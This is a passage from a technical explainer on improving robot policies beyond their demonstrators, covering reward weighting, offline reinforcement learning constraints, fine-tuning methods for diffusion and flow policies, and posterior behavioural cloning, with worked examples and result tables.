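| 1 | 29.8% | 65.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 55.0% | 44.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 0% | 0.89 |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |

Each round multiplies the odds of A over B by e, about 2.7. The probability of B rises at first because B gains most of the probability that C loses, then falls as A overtakes it. D would get a weight of 148, but its probability is zero and stays zero after reweighting, so the expected reward never reaches 1.00. Reweighting can close the variation gap of 0.30 but not the support gap of 0.10.

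In this idealised setting, a second round gives the same result as weighting the original recordings once with α = 10. Dropping recordings is also a special case of weighting, in which the dropped recordings get a weight of 0 and the rest get a weight of 1.

### What weighting costs

Increasing α reduces the effective number of recordings, which is commonly measured as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each recording's weight. For 100 cup recordings in the usual proportions, this number is 62 with α = 5 and 30 with α = 10. As α grows without limit, only the ten recordings of A matter. With fewer effective examples, a network is more likely to memorise accidental details, such as where the cup stood in those ten recordings.

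Discarded demonstrations may also contain useful variety. A clumsy operator may show how to recover from a tilted cup, which a cloned policy must do when its own errors accumulate. Chen, Lessing and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can reduce the range of states in the policy's training data. They recommend filtering for the final stage of training on a task, not for earlier training on broad data.

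Weights can also favour easy situations over good actions. In the earlier example where only the starting position affects the score (0.9 near the mark, 0.5 behind an obstacle), α = 5 gives each easy recording 7.4 times the weight of each hard one. In theory this does no harm, because a factor that is the same for every action in a situation cancels when the probabilities for that situation are rescaled to sum to one. But a real network shares its parameters between situations, so it will fit the easy ones more closely and the hard ones less closely.

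Pfrommer and colleagues tried values of α up to 40 on simulated vehicle tasks and usually got the best results with 10 or 20. Larger values sometimes lowered performance, and they suspect this was because the policy had become less responsive to what it observed. In the extreme case, one recording gets all the weight and the policy repeats that recording's action whatever it observes.

Subtracting a baseline for each situation, such as the average reward of attempts from the same start, fixes this. Both kinds of cup recording then get a weight of exp(0) = 1. Pfrommer and colleagues' second method similarly scores several actions for the same observation and compares each score with the average.

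A baseline doesn't help if the reward depends on something the robot can't observe. In the earlier example of full and empty cups, the operator moves fast only when a cup is empty, so every recorded fast motion gets a reward of 1.0 and every slow one gets 0.7. An ordinary clone can't tell the cups apart, so it moves fast half the time and gets 0.65 on average. Weighting with α = 5 makes it move fast 82% of the time, which lowers its average reward to 0.62.

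### Recombining parts of demonstrations

Weighting whole demonstrations can't separate a good grasp from the poor placement that follows it. The two operators who each did one step well and the other poorly both earned 0.7. Their recordings would therefore get equal weights, and a clone trained on them would still earn 0.7 on average.

Offline reinforcement learning can give credit to individual steps because it estimates Q(s, a), the expected total reward after taking action a in state s. If both grasps leave the cup in the same position, the good grasp has a Q 0.3 higher than the poor one, whoever made it. The same is true of the good placement compared with the poor one. Weighting each step by exp(5Q) would make the policy choose the better option 82% of the time at each step and earn an average reward of 0.89. In *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022)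 describe the goal as a policy that matches the best person in each situation, which could make it better overall than any single person.

Estimates of Q are the weak point because they can be far too high for actions that the data doesn't contain. A policy that maximises Q will favour those overestimated actions. In the robomimic study, two offline methods did much worse than cloning on human data. Yang and colleagues tested TD3+BC, which combines a value estimate with cloning. It scored 41.2% on BlockPush, against 34.4% for cloning, but only 38.8% on a sweeping task, where cloning scored 76.0%. The rewards in this experiment came from the language descriptions, which may explain part of the failure.

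### Matching the demonstrator or staying within its support

Most offline methods limit such errors by penalising distance from the demonstrator. Nahim and colleagues give the standard form, in which β sets how weak the penalty is:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_D) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*(a\mid s) \propto \pi_D(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

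The solution has the same form as reward weighting. In the cup example, Q is just the reward, and β = 5 gives the policy in the table that earns 0.74. A policy that always chose A would earn 0.90, but its KL divergence from the demonstrator is ln 10, or 2.3, so the penalty is 0.46 and its net score is 0.44. The unchanged clone has no penalty and scores 0.60. Always choosing A, the best recorded behaviour, therefore scores lower than plain imitation, only because the demonstrator rarely chose A.

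A *support constraint* instead allows any action that the demonstrator sometimes takes, whatever its frequency. The policy can then choose A every time or with probability 0.90.

The difference matters most when the demonstrator's consistency varies between states. Singh and colleagues give the example of driving, where nearly everyone stops at a red light but people merge onto a highway in many ways, some of them bad. A policy should copy people closely at the light and be selective about merging, and a single value of β can't do both.

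Some invented figures show the conflict. In a wide room, a robot's demonstrator chooses each of five directions equally often, and one direction has a Q 0.2 higher than the rest. In a narrow hallway, the demonstrator goes forward 98% of the time and towards the wall 2% of the time, but because of an estimation error, the estimated Q is 0.3 higher for going towards the wall than for going forward.

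| β | Chooses the best direction in the room | Heads for the wall in the hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 8% |
| 18 | 90% | 82% |

A support constraint that excluded actions recorded less than 5% of the time would permit the best direction in the room and rule out moving into the wall. Without that threshold, it would permit every recorded action, including moving into the wall.

Singh and colleagues tested this in a maze with wide rooms and narrow hallways. Two standard methods, tuned as well as possible, copied the demonstrators' aimless movements in the rooms and never reached the goal. With weaker penalties, the same methods hit the walls in the hallways. Singh and colleagues' method, which succeeded 80% of the time, adjusts the penalty in each state so that it mainly discourages actions that are rare in the data or common but poor.

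They also proved that when how far a policy must depart from the demonstrator varies greatly between states, even the best single penalty strength may allow little reliable improvement. Their measure of this variation was low on D4RL, a widely used set of offline benchmarks. This may explain why ordinary penalties do well there, and it suggests that D4RL results are a poor guide to performance on data from many human operators.

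*ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) shows why two common distance penalties are not good substitutes for a support constraint. Any finite limit on the KL divergence keeps a policy within the demonstrator's support, but it also excludes some policies that are within it. If the demonstrator chose A once in a thousand times, a policy that always chose A would have a divergence of 6.9, so any lower limit would exclude it. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. However tight the limit on this distance, some policies that satisfy it take actions outside the support, because a small step past the edge hardly changes the distance.

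ReFORM builds the constraint into the policy, so it has no penalty strength to tune. It starts with a flow-matching clone, but draws the starting noise uniformly from a ball of fixed radius instead of from a bell curve, which has no outer limit. A second flow model, a *reflected flow* whose output stays inside the ball, then learns which noise to feed into the clone to get a high Q. The clone could have drawn any of this noise itself, so ReFORM only takes actions that the clone could already have produced. Because the noise comes from a flow model instead of a single bell curve, the policy can still keep several distinct strategies.

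Zhang, So and colleagues ran ReFORM with the same settings on 40 tasks from OGBench, an offline benchmark, and compared it with other flow-based methods tuned by hand. ReFORM reached each score threshold at least as often as any of the other methods.

The guarantee depends on how well the clone captures the demonstrator's support. Like other flow policies, the clone can turn some noise into actions between two demonstrated strategies, and ReFORM has to rely on its value estimate to avoid them. ReFORM cannot produce an action such as D, which nobody demonstrated, unless the clone generates it by mistake.

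### When plain cloning is enough

If a demonstrator always takes the same action in a situation, reweighting leaves that action's probability at 100%, and a method restricted to the demonstrator's support can choose only that action. For a single decision, none of these methods can gain more than the variation gap. If repeated demonstrations from the same start earn nearly the same reward, an engineer can skip the scoring and clone them.

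Cloning may also be enough for varied demonstrations if the policy can handle the variation, as the recurrent policy did in the robomimic study. In the CUPID experiments on Lift, the diffusion policy reached its best performance with only about 15% of the demonstrations, but the base policy trained on a random third of them already succeeded every time. Filtering could save some training time there, but it could not raise the success rate.

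## Fine-tuning a clone with reward

Cloning trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator would do. Fine-tuning with reward starts from the clone and makes whatever scores well more likely. The two objectives differ even on a single decision. Suppose a policy stores one adjustable score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, as language models do. A small training step then changes the score of action a in proportion to

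$$\text{cloning:}\;\; \pi_D(a)-\pi(a) \qquad\qquad \text{reward:}\;\; \pi(a)\,\big[R(a)-J(\pi)\big]$$

For an exact clone of the cup demonstrator, the cloning expression is zero for every action, so more cloning changes nothing. The reward expression is +0.03 for A, +0.06 for B and −0.09 for C. B gains more than A at first because the clone tries it six times as often. The reward expression is zero for D because the clone never tries D and so never receives its reward of 1.0.

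The objectives also cover different situations. The cloning loss uses only states from the recordings, while expected reward averages over the policy's own attempts, including those in which its errors have left the cup hanging at a tilt. A clone can therefore gain from fine-tuning even if its demonstrator was perfect.

### The best policy near the clone

Training on reward alone can destroy useful behaviour that the clone has already learned, so many methods penalise departures from the clone. With π₀ for the clone and β for the strength of the penalty, the objective for a single decision is

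$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[R(a)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The solution has the same form as in offline reinforcement learning, except that β here sets how strong the penalty is, not how weak:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, rearrange the solution to get R(a) = β log(π\*(a)/π₀(a)) + β log Z, and substitute that into the objective. The objective becomes β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best when π equals π\*.

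Reweighting the recordings by exp(αR) gives the same policy if α = 1/β, so a weaker penalty concentrates more probability on A. In a task with many decisions, the *advantage* replaces R, as Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) explain in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, a paper on a robot model from Physical Intelligence. An action's advantage is the total reward it leads to, minus the policy's average total reward from the same situation.

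If two actions earn the same reward, fine-tuning doesn't change how often the clone picks one relative to the other. For example, a clone that pushes a block clockwise in 70% of attempts and anticlockwise in 30% would keep those proportions if both directions work equally well.

As with reweighting, an action with zero probability stays at zero, but a tiny probability can grow. Suppose the clone chose D once in a thousand decisions, at the expense of C. The best policy would choose D about 0.5% of the time with β = 0.2 and about 60% of the time with β = 0.02.

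### How practical training can leave the support

The formula describes a policy that can adjust each action's probability separately. A neural network uses the same parameters for similar actions, so making one motion more likely usually changes the probability of similar motions too, including some that nobody recorded.

Policies with continuous actions can also drift away from the clone's usual actions. Suppose a clone lowers the cup at 10 cm/s on average, its speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm/s, and each extra cm/s adds 0.05 to the reward. The best policy under the penalty is then a bell curve of the same width, with its centre moved up by 0.05/β. With β = 0.02, the new average is 12.5 cm/s, a speed the clone reached or exceeded only about 0.6% of the time. If the engineer now measures the penalty from this new policy and repeats the process, the average rises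 to 15 cm/s, which the clone would almost never have tried.

This works only if each step toward D raises the reward. A policy could reach D gradually if starting to lower the cup slightly earlier in the swing saved time without causing trouble. If the intermediate versions spilled the coffee, training would return the policy toward its earlier behavior.

### Policy gradients through the denoising steps

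Policy-gradient methods estimate the reward expression above from sampled attempts. The most common one for this purpose, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), takes several training steps on each batch of attempts. To keep those steps small, it uses a clipped objective, which Nahim and colleagues write as

$$\min\big(r\hat A,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big), \qquad r=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

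where  is the estimated advantage. With ε = 0.2, raising a good action's probability from 10% to 12% improves the objective. Raising it further brings no extra benefit until the policy has collected new attempts.

PPO needs the probability of each action, which is intractable for a diffusion policy, as *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* (2025) points out. Many different denoising paths can end at the same chunk, and the probability would have to include them all. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) introduced a method called DPPO that treats every denoising step as a small decision of its own:

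1. The policy starts from random noise and denoises it in K steps. At each step, the network predicts a mean and the policy adds a little Gaussian noise, so the probability of that step follows from the bell-curve formula.
2. The robot executes the finished chunk and receives a reward.
3. Training estimates the chunk's advantage and credits it to all K steps. Earlier, noisier steps get less weight, according to the description in *OGPO* (2026).
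4. PPO's clipped update adjusts each step.

Each denoising step counts as a decision, so an attempt with 20 chunks and 10 denoising steps per chunk becomes a sequence of 200 decisions. The noise also lets the policy explore. Later denoising steps tend to pull a disturbed chunk back towards a plausible motion, so the robot tries variations of what it knows instead of random jerks. "Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization" (DPPO) fine-tuned policies in simulation and transferred one to a real robot for a long, multi-stage manipulation task.

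Ordinary flow-matching policies add no noise after the start, so their individual steps have no probabilities to adjust. *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies with Density Transport* (Lei, Daniilidis and Loquercio, 2026) reviews the workarounds. Some methods add noise to each step. Others replace the action's log-probability with a lower bound that is easier to compute. These can fail to make bad actions less likely, because reducing the lower bound doesn't guarantee that the true probability falls.

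Their own method, RLDT, moves sampled actions in the direction that raises their estimated future reward, then trains the flow to produce the moved actions, all without using probabilities. An extra term pushes the samples apart so they don't all collapse onto one action.

### Choosing the clone's noise

A second family of methods leaves the clone's parameters unchanged. Once the starting noise is fixed, a flow policy, or a diffusion policy that adds no noise during denoising, always produces the same chunk. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a small second policy to choose the noise. The method, DSRL, treats the frozen clone as part of the robot. The small policy outputs a noise vector, the clone turns it into a chunk, the robot executes the chunk, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm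 learns which noise leads to reward.

In a simplified cup example, the clone's noise is a random number between 0 and 1. Values below 0.1 produce A, values from 0.1 to 0.7 produce B, and higher values produce C. A noise policy that always outputs 0.05 makes the robot choose A every time and earn 0.9, but no noise value makes it choose D.

Many noise vectors lead to nearly the same action, and one version of DSRL uses this to learn from fewer attempts by the robot. It learns the value of actions from the robot's experience, then runs the clone on random noise, without moving the robot, to learn which action each noise vector produces. On the simulated Square task, this version needed about half as many samples as one that learned the value of noise directly. Across a set of simulated tasks, DSRL needed at least five to ten times fewer samples than earlier ways of fine-tuning diffusion policies.

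The quality of the demonstrations affected the initial clone more than the fine-tuned policy. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues cloned the "better", "okay" and "worse" robomimic operators separately on the Can task. The clones' initial success rates differed widely, but during fine-tuning only the clone of the worse operators lagged, and it soon caught up. Training the clone for 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000 epochs also made almost no difference to the outcome. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that too much cloning can harm later training. The Can task may be too easy to reveal that problem.

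DSRL can improve a clone only if the clone can already produce better actions than it usually does. Its developers warn that a clone trained on very narrow data may produce too few different actions for the noise policy to choose from, and they cannot predict how much a given clone can improve. Posterior behavioural cloning addresses the lack of variety by widening the range of actions the clone produces before fine-tuning.

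### Adding small corrections

If a clone always lowers a peg 3 mm to the left of the hole, no choice of noise will fix it. A *residual policy* can. It sees the situation and the clone's proposed action, and adds a correction:

$$a = a_{\text{clone}} + a_{\text{correction}}, \qquad \text{each component of } a_{\text{correction}} \text{ between } -\xi \text{ and } \xi$$

The limit ξ keeps early exploration close to what the clone would do. A correction of a few millimetres can produce an action that nobody demonstrated, but it can't replace the clone's strategy with a very different one. The right limit depends on the task, since a tight limit may exclude the needed action and a loose one lets early exploration move further from the clone.

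In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025) train a residual policy for each of many tasks and then train the original model on the results. They first collect successful attempts by the frozen clone. During reinforcement learning, half of each training batch comes from those successes and half from new attempts, so the value estimate is always trained on some good behaviour. Performance usually drops at first, because the corrections lead the robot into unfamiliar states, and then rises above 95% on every task they use for the next stage.

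In that stage, the clone runs for a random number of steps before the residual policy takes over, so the recordings show how to recover from the clone's mistakes. Supervised training on these recordings produces the final model, which is also a clone, but of a better demonstrator.

The researchers compared this model with ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations, using three sets of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The average success rate rose from 93.4% to 97.2% for π₀, a flow-matching model, and from 91.8% to 99.2% for OpenVLA, which predicts tokens. In a separate experiment, training on the clone's own successful attempts worked less well, which suggests that the corrections added something that selecting successful attempts could not.

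Residual policies don't always learn quickly. In *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, Dodeja, Biza and colleagues tested one called Policy Decorator. It improved modestly on the clone in the Can task, but in the Square task it needed much more practice to get back to the clone's original level.

### Comparing actions within a group

PPO usually trains a second network to estimate the average reward from each situation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) estimates it by sampling several actions from the same situation and comparing their rewards. For a group of G actions with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of action i is

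$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

A group of ten cup actions in the usual proportions has a mean reward of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.205. The advantages are therefore +1.46 for A, +0.49 for B and −1.46 for C.

The original GRPO puts these advantages into PPO's clipped objective. Pfrommer and colleagues instead use them in flow matching, weighting each sampled chunk by exp(2Â). For the cup, one ideal round of this weighting gives A 54%, B 46% and C 0.5%. The KL formula gives the same policy with β = 0.205/2, or about 0.1.

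Dividing by the standard deviation thus sets the penalty separately in each situation. If all rewards were ten times closer together, β would also be ten times smaller and the policy would change just as much. This helps when small differences matter, but when they are noise, training makes the policy more confident in actions that scored higher by chance. If all ten rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group gives no reason to prefer any action.

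*VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRPO raised the average success rate of π₀.₅, a successor to π₀, from 48.6% to 59.2% on six simulated tasks. Success rose on five of them but fell from 38.3% to 32.8% on the task of handing over a microphone.

### The unicycle experiment

Pfrommer and colleagues defined the two kinds of suboptimality and, in the same study, tested whether reward can overcome both. They simulated a small vehicle in a walled square two metres wide. The vehicle can turn and vary its speed between 0 and 1 m/s. It starts in a random position and has to reach a random goal.

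The demonstrator is a program that the researchers deliberately made inconsistent. For each attempt, it picks a random cruising speed between 0.2 and 1.0 m/s and random settings for how sharply it corrects its direction and speed. It then drives towards the goal for a random time between 0.1 and 6.4 seconds. The researchers recorded 30,000 demonstrations.

They wrote six rewards. The simplest penalizes the distance from the goal at the end of an attempt. Each of the others adds one more penalty to this one, for the time taken, the final speed, hitting a wall, facing the wrong way at the end or using the controls too strongly. All the penalties together make up the *cost* of an attempt.

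The study compares plain cloning with two fine-tuning methods, GRPO and repeated reweighting, which adds each round's new attempts to the dataset. Both methods go through ten rounds of data collection. Each round adds 20% to the training set, so the set grows about sixfold, by roughly 150,000 attempts.

GRPO needs rewards for ten chunks from the same starting point, which a real robot could obtain only by returning to that point ten times. The researchers avoid this with a *reward surrogate*, a network that predicts a chunk's reward from the observation without running the chunk. Each training cycle works as follows:

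1. The policy proposes ten chunks for one observation.
2. An *explorer* changes each chunk slightly.
3. The surrogate scores the changed chunks.
4. The policy trains on them, with better ones counting more.
5. When the policy stops improving in real runs, it collects new attempts, and the surrogate trains on their true rewards.

The last step corrects the surrogate's overestimates of reward. As the policy changes, it can produce unfamiliar chunks that the surrogate overrates. Its predicted reward then rises while its true reward stalls, which triggers a new round of data collection. The new attempts include the overrated chunks, so the surrogate learns their true reward.

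The explorer is meant to reach actions outside the demonstrator's support. It adds smooth bumps to the commands, because independent noise on every command would make the vehicle jitter and most of the changes would cancel out. Each bump has a random centre and height and lasts for between one sixteenth and one quarter of the chunk. For example, a bump might make the vehicle brake a little harder for half a second. The vehicle drives the changed chunks in the reweighting method, but in GRPO only the surrogate evaluates them, so testing a bad change uses no attempts.

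The researchers also have the policy generate a duration for each chunk. Most policies generate a fixed number of actions, so they can't learn to finish early. Here, training stretches or compresses every recorded chunk to the same number of points and stores the original duration as an extra value at each point. When the policy generates a new chunk, the program resamples the actions to fit the generated duration. The explorer also varies this duration.

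The clone performed about as well as the demonstrator on all six rewards, as the theory predicts. Both fine-tuning methods did much better, and GRPO beat repeated reweighting on every reward. GRPO's cost was generally 50% to 85% lower than the clone's. With the reward that penalises time, both methods also produced policies that were faster than the demonstrator.

The reward that penalises final speed is the most direct test of support suboptimality, because the demonstrator always aims for at least 0.2 m/s and so never brakes to a stop at the goal. Without the explorer, the policies trained with both methods still reached the goal with some speed. With the largest bumps, their final speeds were much lower, and GRPO's was close to zero. For most of the other rewards, the explorer made less difference to the reweighting method, probably because the demonstrations already contained good enough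 actions.

The reduction in cost looks large partly because the demonstrator was so poor. Many of its recordings end long before the vehicle could reach the goal, so choosing a sensible duration would by itself reduce the cost considerably. The recordings also include slowing from 1.0 to 0.2 m/s, so the explorer only had to extend that manoeuvre to brake to a stop.

The experiment is also much simpler than a real robot task. The vehicle's state is fully visible, the researchers wrote the rewards by hand, and each attempt is a single chunk. The policy never has to act on the results of its earlier choices, so errors can't compound. A real robot would need about nine days of continuous driving to make 150,000 five-second attempts, not counting resets.

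### Results on real robots

Real robots have learned from far fewer attempts. DSRL used tens of attempts per task in experiments with single-task policies and π₀. Shi and colleagues describe another approach, RLToken, which keeps the learning problem small by training on a compact representation from a pretrained robot model.

Dodeja and colleagues use the clone's own probabilities to give reinforcement learning a head start. Their method, Q2RL, assumes that demonstrators choose actions in proportion to exp(Q/α), where Q is the expected future reward. Rearranging that assumption gives an estimate of Q:

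$$\hat Q(s,a)=V(s)+\alpha\log\pi_0(a\mid s)+\alpha H(s)$$

Here V is the clone's average reward from state s, and H is the entropy of the clone's choices. The method learns V from 30 to 100 of the clone's attempts, depending on the task. During training, the clone and a new policy each propose an action, and the robot executes the one with the higher estimate. As the robot gains experience, training updates the new policy's estimate but not the clone's.

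The assumption treats frequent actions as good ones. For the cup, with α = 1, the formula gives B 0.99, C 0.29 and A −0.80, so A, the best recorded action, ranks last. The new policy can still learn to prefer A from its own attempts. When the researchers tested clones that broke the assumption on a simulated lifting task, success fell at first and then recovered.

Amin and colleagues ran the largest real-robot study covered here. Their method, RECAP, trains a network to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds, with a large penalty for failure. It uses these predictions to label every recorded action as having a positive or negative advantage. The robot model then trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the model controls the robot, it always receives the positive label.

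In the cup example, suppose a positive label means better than average. The average is 0.60, so A and B both qualify. A policy given the positive label would choose A 14% of the time and B 86%, and would earn 0.73. If it then collected new data, the average would be 0.73 and only A would qualify, so the next policy would earn 0.90. The average rises with each round, but D never appears in the data.

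The table compares fine-tuned policies with the policies they started from. *Throughput* is the number of successful completions per hour, so it depends on both speed and success rate.

| Method and task | Before | After | New practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSRL, cube into bowl | 2 of 10 succeed | 9 of 10 | About 40 attempts |
| DSRL with π₀, turning on a toaster | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 80 attempts |
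| DSRL with π₀, spoon onto plate | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 65 attempts |
| Q2RL, inserting a peg | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Up to 2.5 hours |
| Q2RL, assembling a pipe | 4 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Up to 2.5 hours |
| Q2RL, collecting parts after a change of layout | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | Up to 2.5 hours |
| RECAP, folding T-shirts and shorts | Throughput 1 | 1.5 | 600 attempts |
| RECAP, assembling boxes | Throughput 1 | 2 | 1,920 attempts |
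| RECAP, folding a shirt with its collar up | Often fails | 97% succeed | 1,200 attempts |

Some of these differences, such as the toaster result, are too large to be luck. The spoon result is less certain, because a gain of four or more successes would occur about 9% of the time even if fine-tuning had no effect. Dodeja and colleagues also report results for the best saved version of each policy, which makes their success rates somewhat too high.

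Success depended on the method. On the cube task, a standard algorithm that learned from the demonstrations and new attempts without a clone failed all ten test trials. IBRL, an earlier method that also switches between a clone and a new policy, reached 95% success on the peg task but failed every time on the other two Q2RL tasks. It also twice pressed the arm against the board hard enough to trigger a fault, which Q2RL never did.

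Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two alternatives on the T-shirt task, using the same data. One weighted each action by its advantage and the other was a version of PPO. Both had much lower throughput than RECAP. Advantage weighting reached a reasonable success rate, but the policy it produced was slow. The researchers had to restrict PPO to very small updates to keep it stable, because the data came from older policies.

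RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on harder tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso. The comparison policy had already learned from demonstrations of the same task, so the gain came from the new data collected on the robots. For box assembly, that data included 720 attempts, out of 1,920, in which an operator could step in to correct the robot. The T-shirt result is clearer evidence of the effect of reward because the robots practised without corrections, but success there was already close to its maximum, and most of the improvement was in speed.

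More practice did not always help immediately. Throughput on the box task fell after the first round of RECAP before doubling after the second.

Many of these gains probably come from correcting the clone's mistakes, not from surpassing the demonstrator. Dodeja and colleagues trained their clones only on successful demonstrations, yet the pipe clone succeeded 20% of the time. Fine-tuning raised that to 75%, which is still below the demonstrations, where every attempt succeeds. In the parts task, the clone had succeeded 95% of the time before the researchers added a second part to each bin and moved the parts. Fine-tuning mostly helped the robot adapt to those changes.

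Their recordings of the fine-tuned pipe policy fit this explanation. The robot used the clone's actions to grasp the pipe and bring it to the fixture, then switched to the new policy for the insertion, where small errors matter most. It also learned to realign the pipe after a failed insertion.

None of the real-robot methods searches systematically for missing actions. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP explores only through the randomness of its policy and human corrections, which they consider reasonable when the clone already behaves sensibly. Both RECAP and Q2RL still relied on people to judge success and reset the scene between attempts.

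### What changes compared with imitation

| | Clone | Clone fine-tuned with reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Close to the demonstrator's at best in most cases, and lower if errors compound | Moves towards the best action that training can reach |
| Spread of actions | Copies, narrows or averages the demonstrator's variation | Concentrates on high-scoring actions, and may add new ones near the old |
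| Speed | Roughly the demonstrator's pace | Faster if the reward penalises time and the policy can shorten its motions |
| Data needed | Demonstrations | Demonstrations plus new attempts, from about 40 to 2,000 per task on real robots and about 150,000 in the unicycle simulation |
| Dependence on the reward | None | Strong, since the policy also learns to exploit errors in the reward |

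## Widening the range of actions a clone will try

If ten recordings of the cup decision don't include A, the smooth lowering motion, fine-tuning methods such as DSRL and RECAP have no attempts at it to reinforce. The simplest remedy is to make the clone sometimes act at random.

### Random actions everywhere

Suppose the clone follows its usual probabilities most of the time, but with probability α picks evenly among all M available actions:

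$$\pi(a\mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid s) + \frac{\alpha}{M}$$

Every action now has a probability of at least α/M, but the robot also acts at random at moments that allow no mistakes. In a task with 100 steps and five actions at each step, where one wrong action ruins the attempt, an otherwise perfect clone with α = 1% would succeed only 45% of the time. Keeping its success rate at 95% requires an α of about 0.064%, and the robot would then try a given missing action about once in 7,800 visits to a situation.

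Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that this trade-off can't be avoided in general. In their example, half of all attempts start in a state that requires the right action at every remaining step. The other half start in states where the demonstrator chooses evenly between two actions. One of these states appears only about once in T recordings, so the recordings may include just one of its two actions, and the clone would then try the other only through the noise. To keep the noisy clone's expected reward within ε of the demonstrator's, α can be at most 32ε. The clone's action coverage, the lowest ratio of its probability for an action to the demonstrator's, is then at most 64ε/M.

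The upper bound on an ordinary clone's shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/T, so an engineer who wants to keep that guarantee must use less noise as the recordings accumulate. Finding a missing action can then take on the order of MT/(H²S log T) times as many attempts as the demonstrator would need, where S is the number of states and H is the number of steps.

### Posterior behavioural cloning

A better approach is to add randomness only where the recordings say little about the demonstrator. An ordinary clone treats the recorded frequencies as the demonstrator's true probabilities. But ten recordings without A are also what a demonstrator who uses A 10% of the time would produce in about one dataset in three. Posterior behavioural cloning averages over all the demonstrators that could have produced the recordings, giving more weight to those that explain them better. If all possible demonstrators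 are equally likely at the outset, the average has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{post}}(a\mid s)=\frac{n(a)+1}{n+M}$$

Here n is the number of recorded visits to state s, and n(a) is the number of those visits on which the demonstrator took action a. In a state that no recording reaches, all actions are equally likely, as they are for the ordinary clone. The formula can also be written as

$$\pi_{\text{post}}(a\mid s)=\frac{n}{n+M}\cdot\frac{n(a)}{n}+\frac{M}{n+M}\cdot\frac{1}{M}$$

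which is the ordinary clone plus uniform noise, except that the share of noise, M/(n + M), falls as the recordings accumulate. The table compares two states with five actions each. It gives the probability of an action that the recordings don't contain.

| Policy | State recorded 10 times | State recorded 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clone | 0 | 0 |
| Clone with 10% uniform noise | 1/50 | 1/50 |
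| Posterior | 1/15 | 1/1005 |

Sampling from the posterior produces the missing action more often than uniform noise does in the first state, where the demonstrator may well use it. In the second state, the demonstrator almost certainly uses the action rarely or never, and sampling from the posterior produces it 20 times less often than uniform noise does.

A rough calculation shows why this lowers the reward so little. Suppose the robot reaches some state with probability p. The recordings then contain that state about pT times, so the posterior produces a random action there on about M/(pT) of visits. The chance of reaching the state and acting at random is p × M/(pT) = M/T, which doesn't depend on how common the state is. Summing over S states and H steps, with each random action lowering the reward by at most H, gives a loss on the order of H²SM/T.

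That is still about M times the clone's own guaranteed shortfall. Wagenmaker and colleagues remove the extra factor by using the posterior only a fraction of the time:

$$\pi=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{clone}}+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{post}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{\max\{M,\;H,\;\log(HT)\}}$$

The other two terms in the maximum keep the guarantee valid when attempts are long or the dataset is very large. With a very large dataset, the method also smooths the posterior slightly more.

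Their first theorem is that this mixture has the same bound on its shortfall as the ordinary clone, up to a constant factor, and with high probability covers everything the demonstrator does. For an action the demonstrator takes less than about 1/M of the time, the mixture needs roughly M + H times as many attempts as the demonstrator, ignoring logarithms. For more common actions, this factor can be up to M times larger. Apart from the logarithms, these factors don't grow with the number of recordings, whereas they do with uniform noise.

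In their second theorem, they prove that no other method can do much better. In the proof, the demonstrator nearly always takes the one good action, but once in every 2T decisions it takes one particular bad action. The recordings usually don't show which bad action it is. A learner that must match the clone's guarantee can make only a few mistakes and has to spread them over all the possible bad actions, so its coverage can be at most on the order of (log T)/M. The mixture comes close to this limit when an attempt has no more steps than there are actions.

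In the earlier three-action example, a clone trained on four recordings of the same action earned nothing and could never improve. The posterior gives each of the other two actions a probability of 1/7, and the mixture, with α = 1/3, gives each 1/21. The robot would need 21 attempts on average to find the good action, and fine-tuning could then make the robot choose it more often.

### Posterior cloning with continuous actions

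A robot rarely visits exactly the same state twice, and its commands are continuous, so counting how often the demonstrator took each action in each state doesn't work. Wagenmaker and colleagues start with a simpler case, in which the demonstrator's actions follow a bell curve around an unknown mean. If the actions and the initial uncertainty about the mean both have a standard deviation of 1, the uncertainty about the mean after n recordings has a variance of 1/(n + 1). Its standard deviation is 0.30 after ten recordings and 0.03 after 1,000. Drawing from the posterior then means drawing an action from the clone and adding noise with that standard deviation.

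For real policies, they estimate the uncertainty with an *ensemble*, a set of networks trained separately for the same job:

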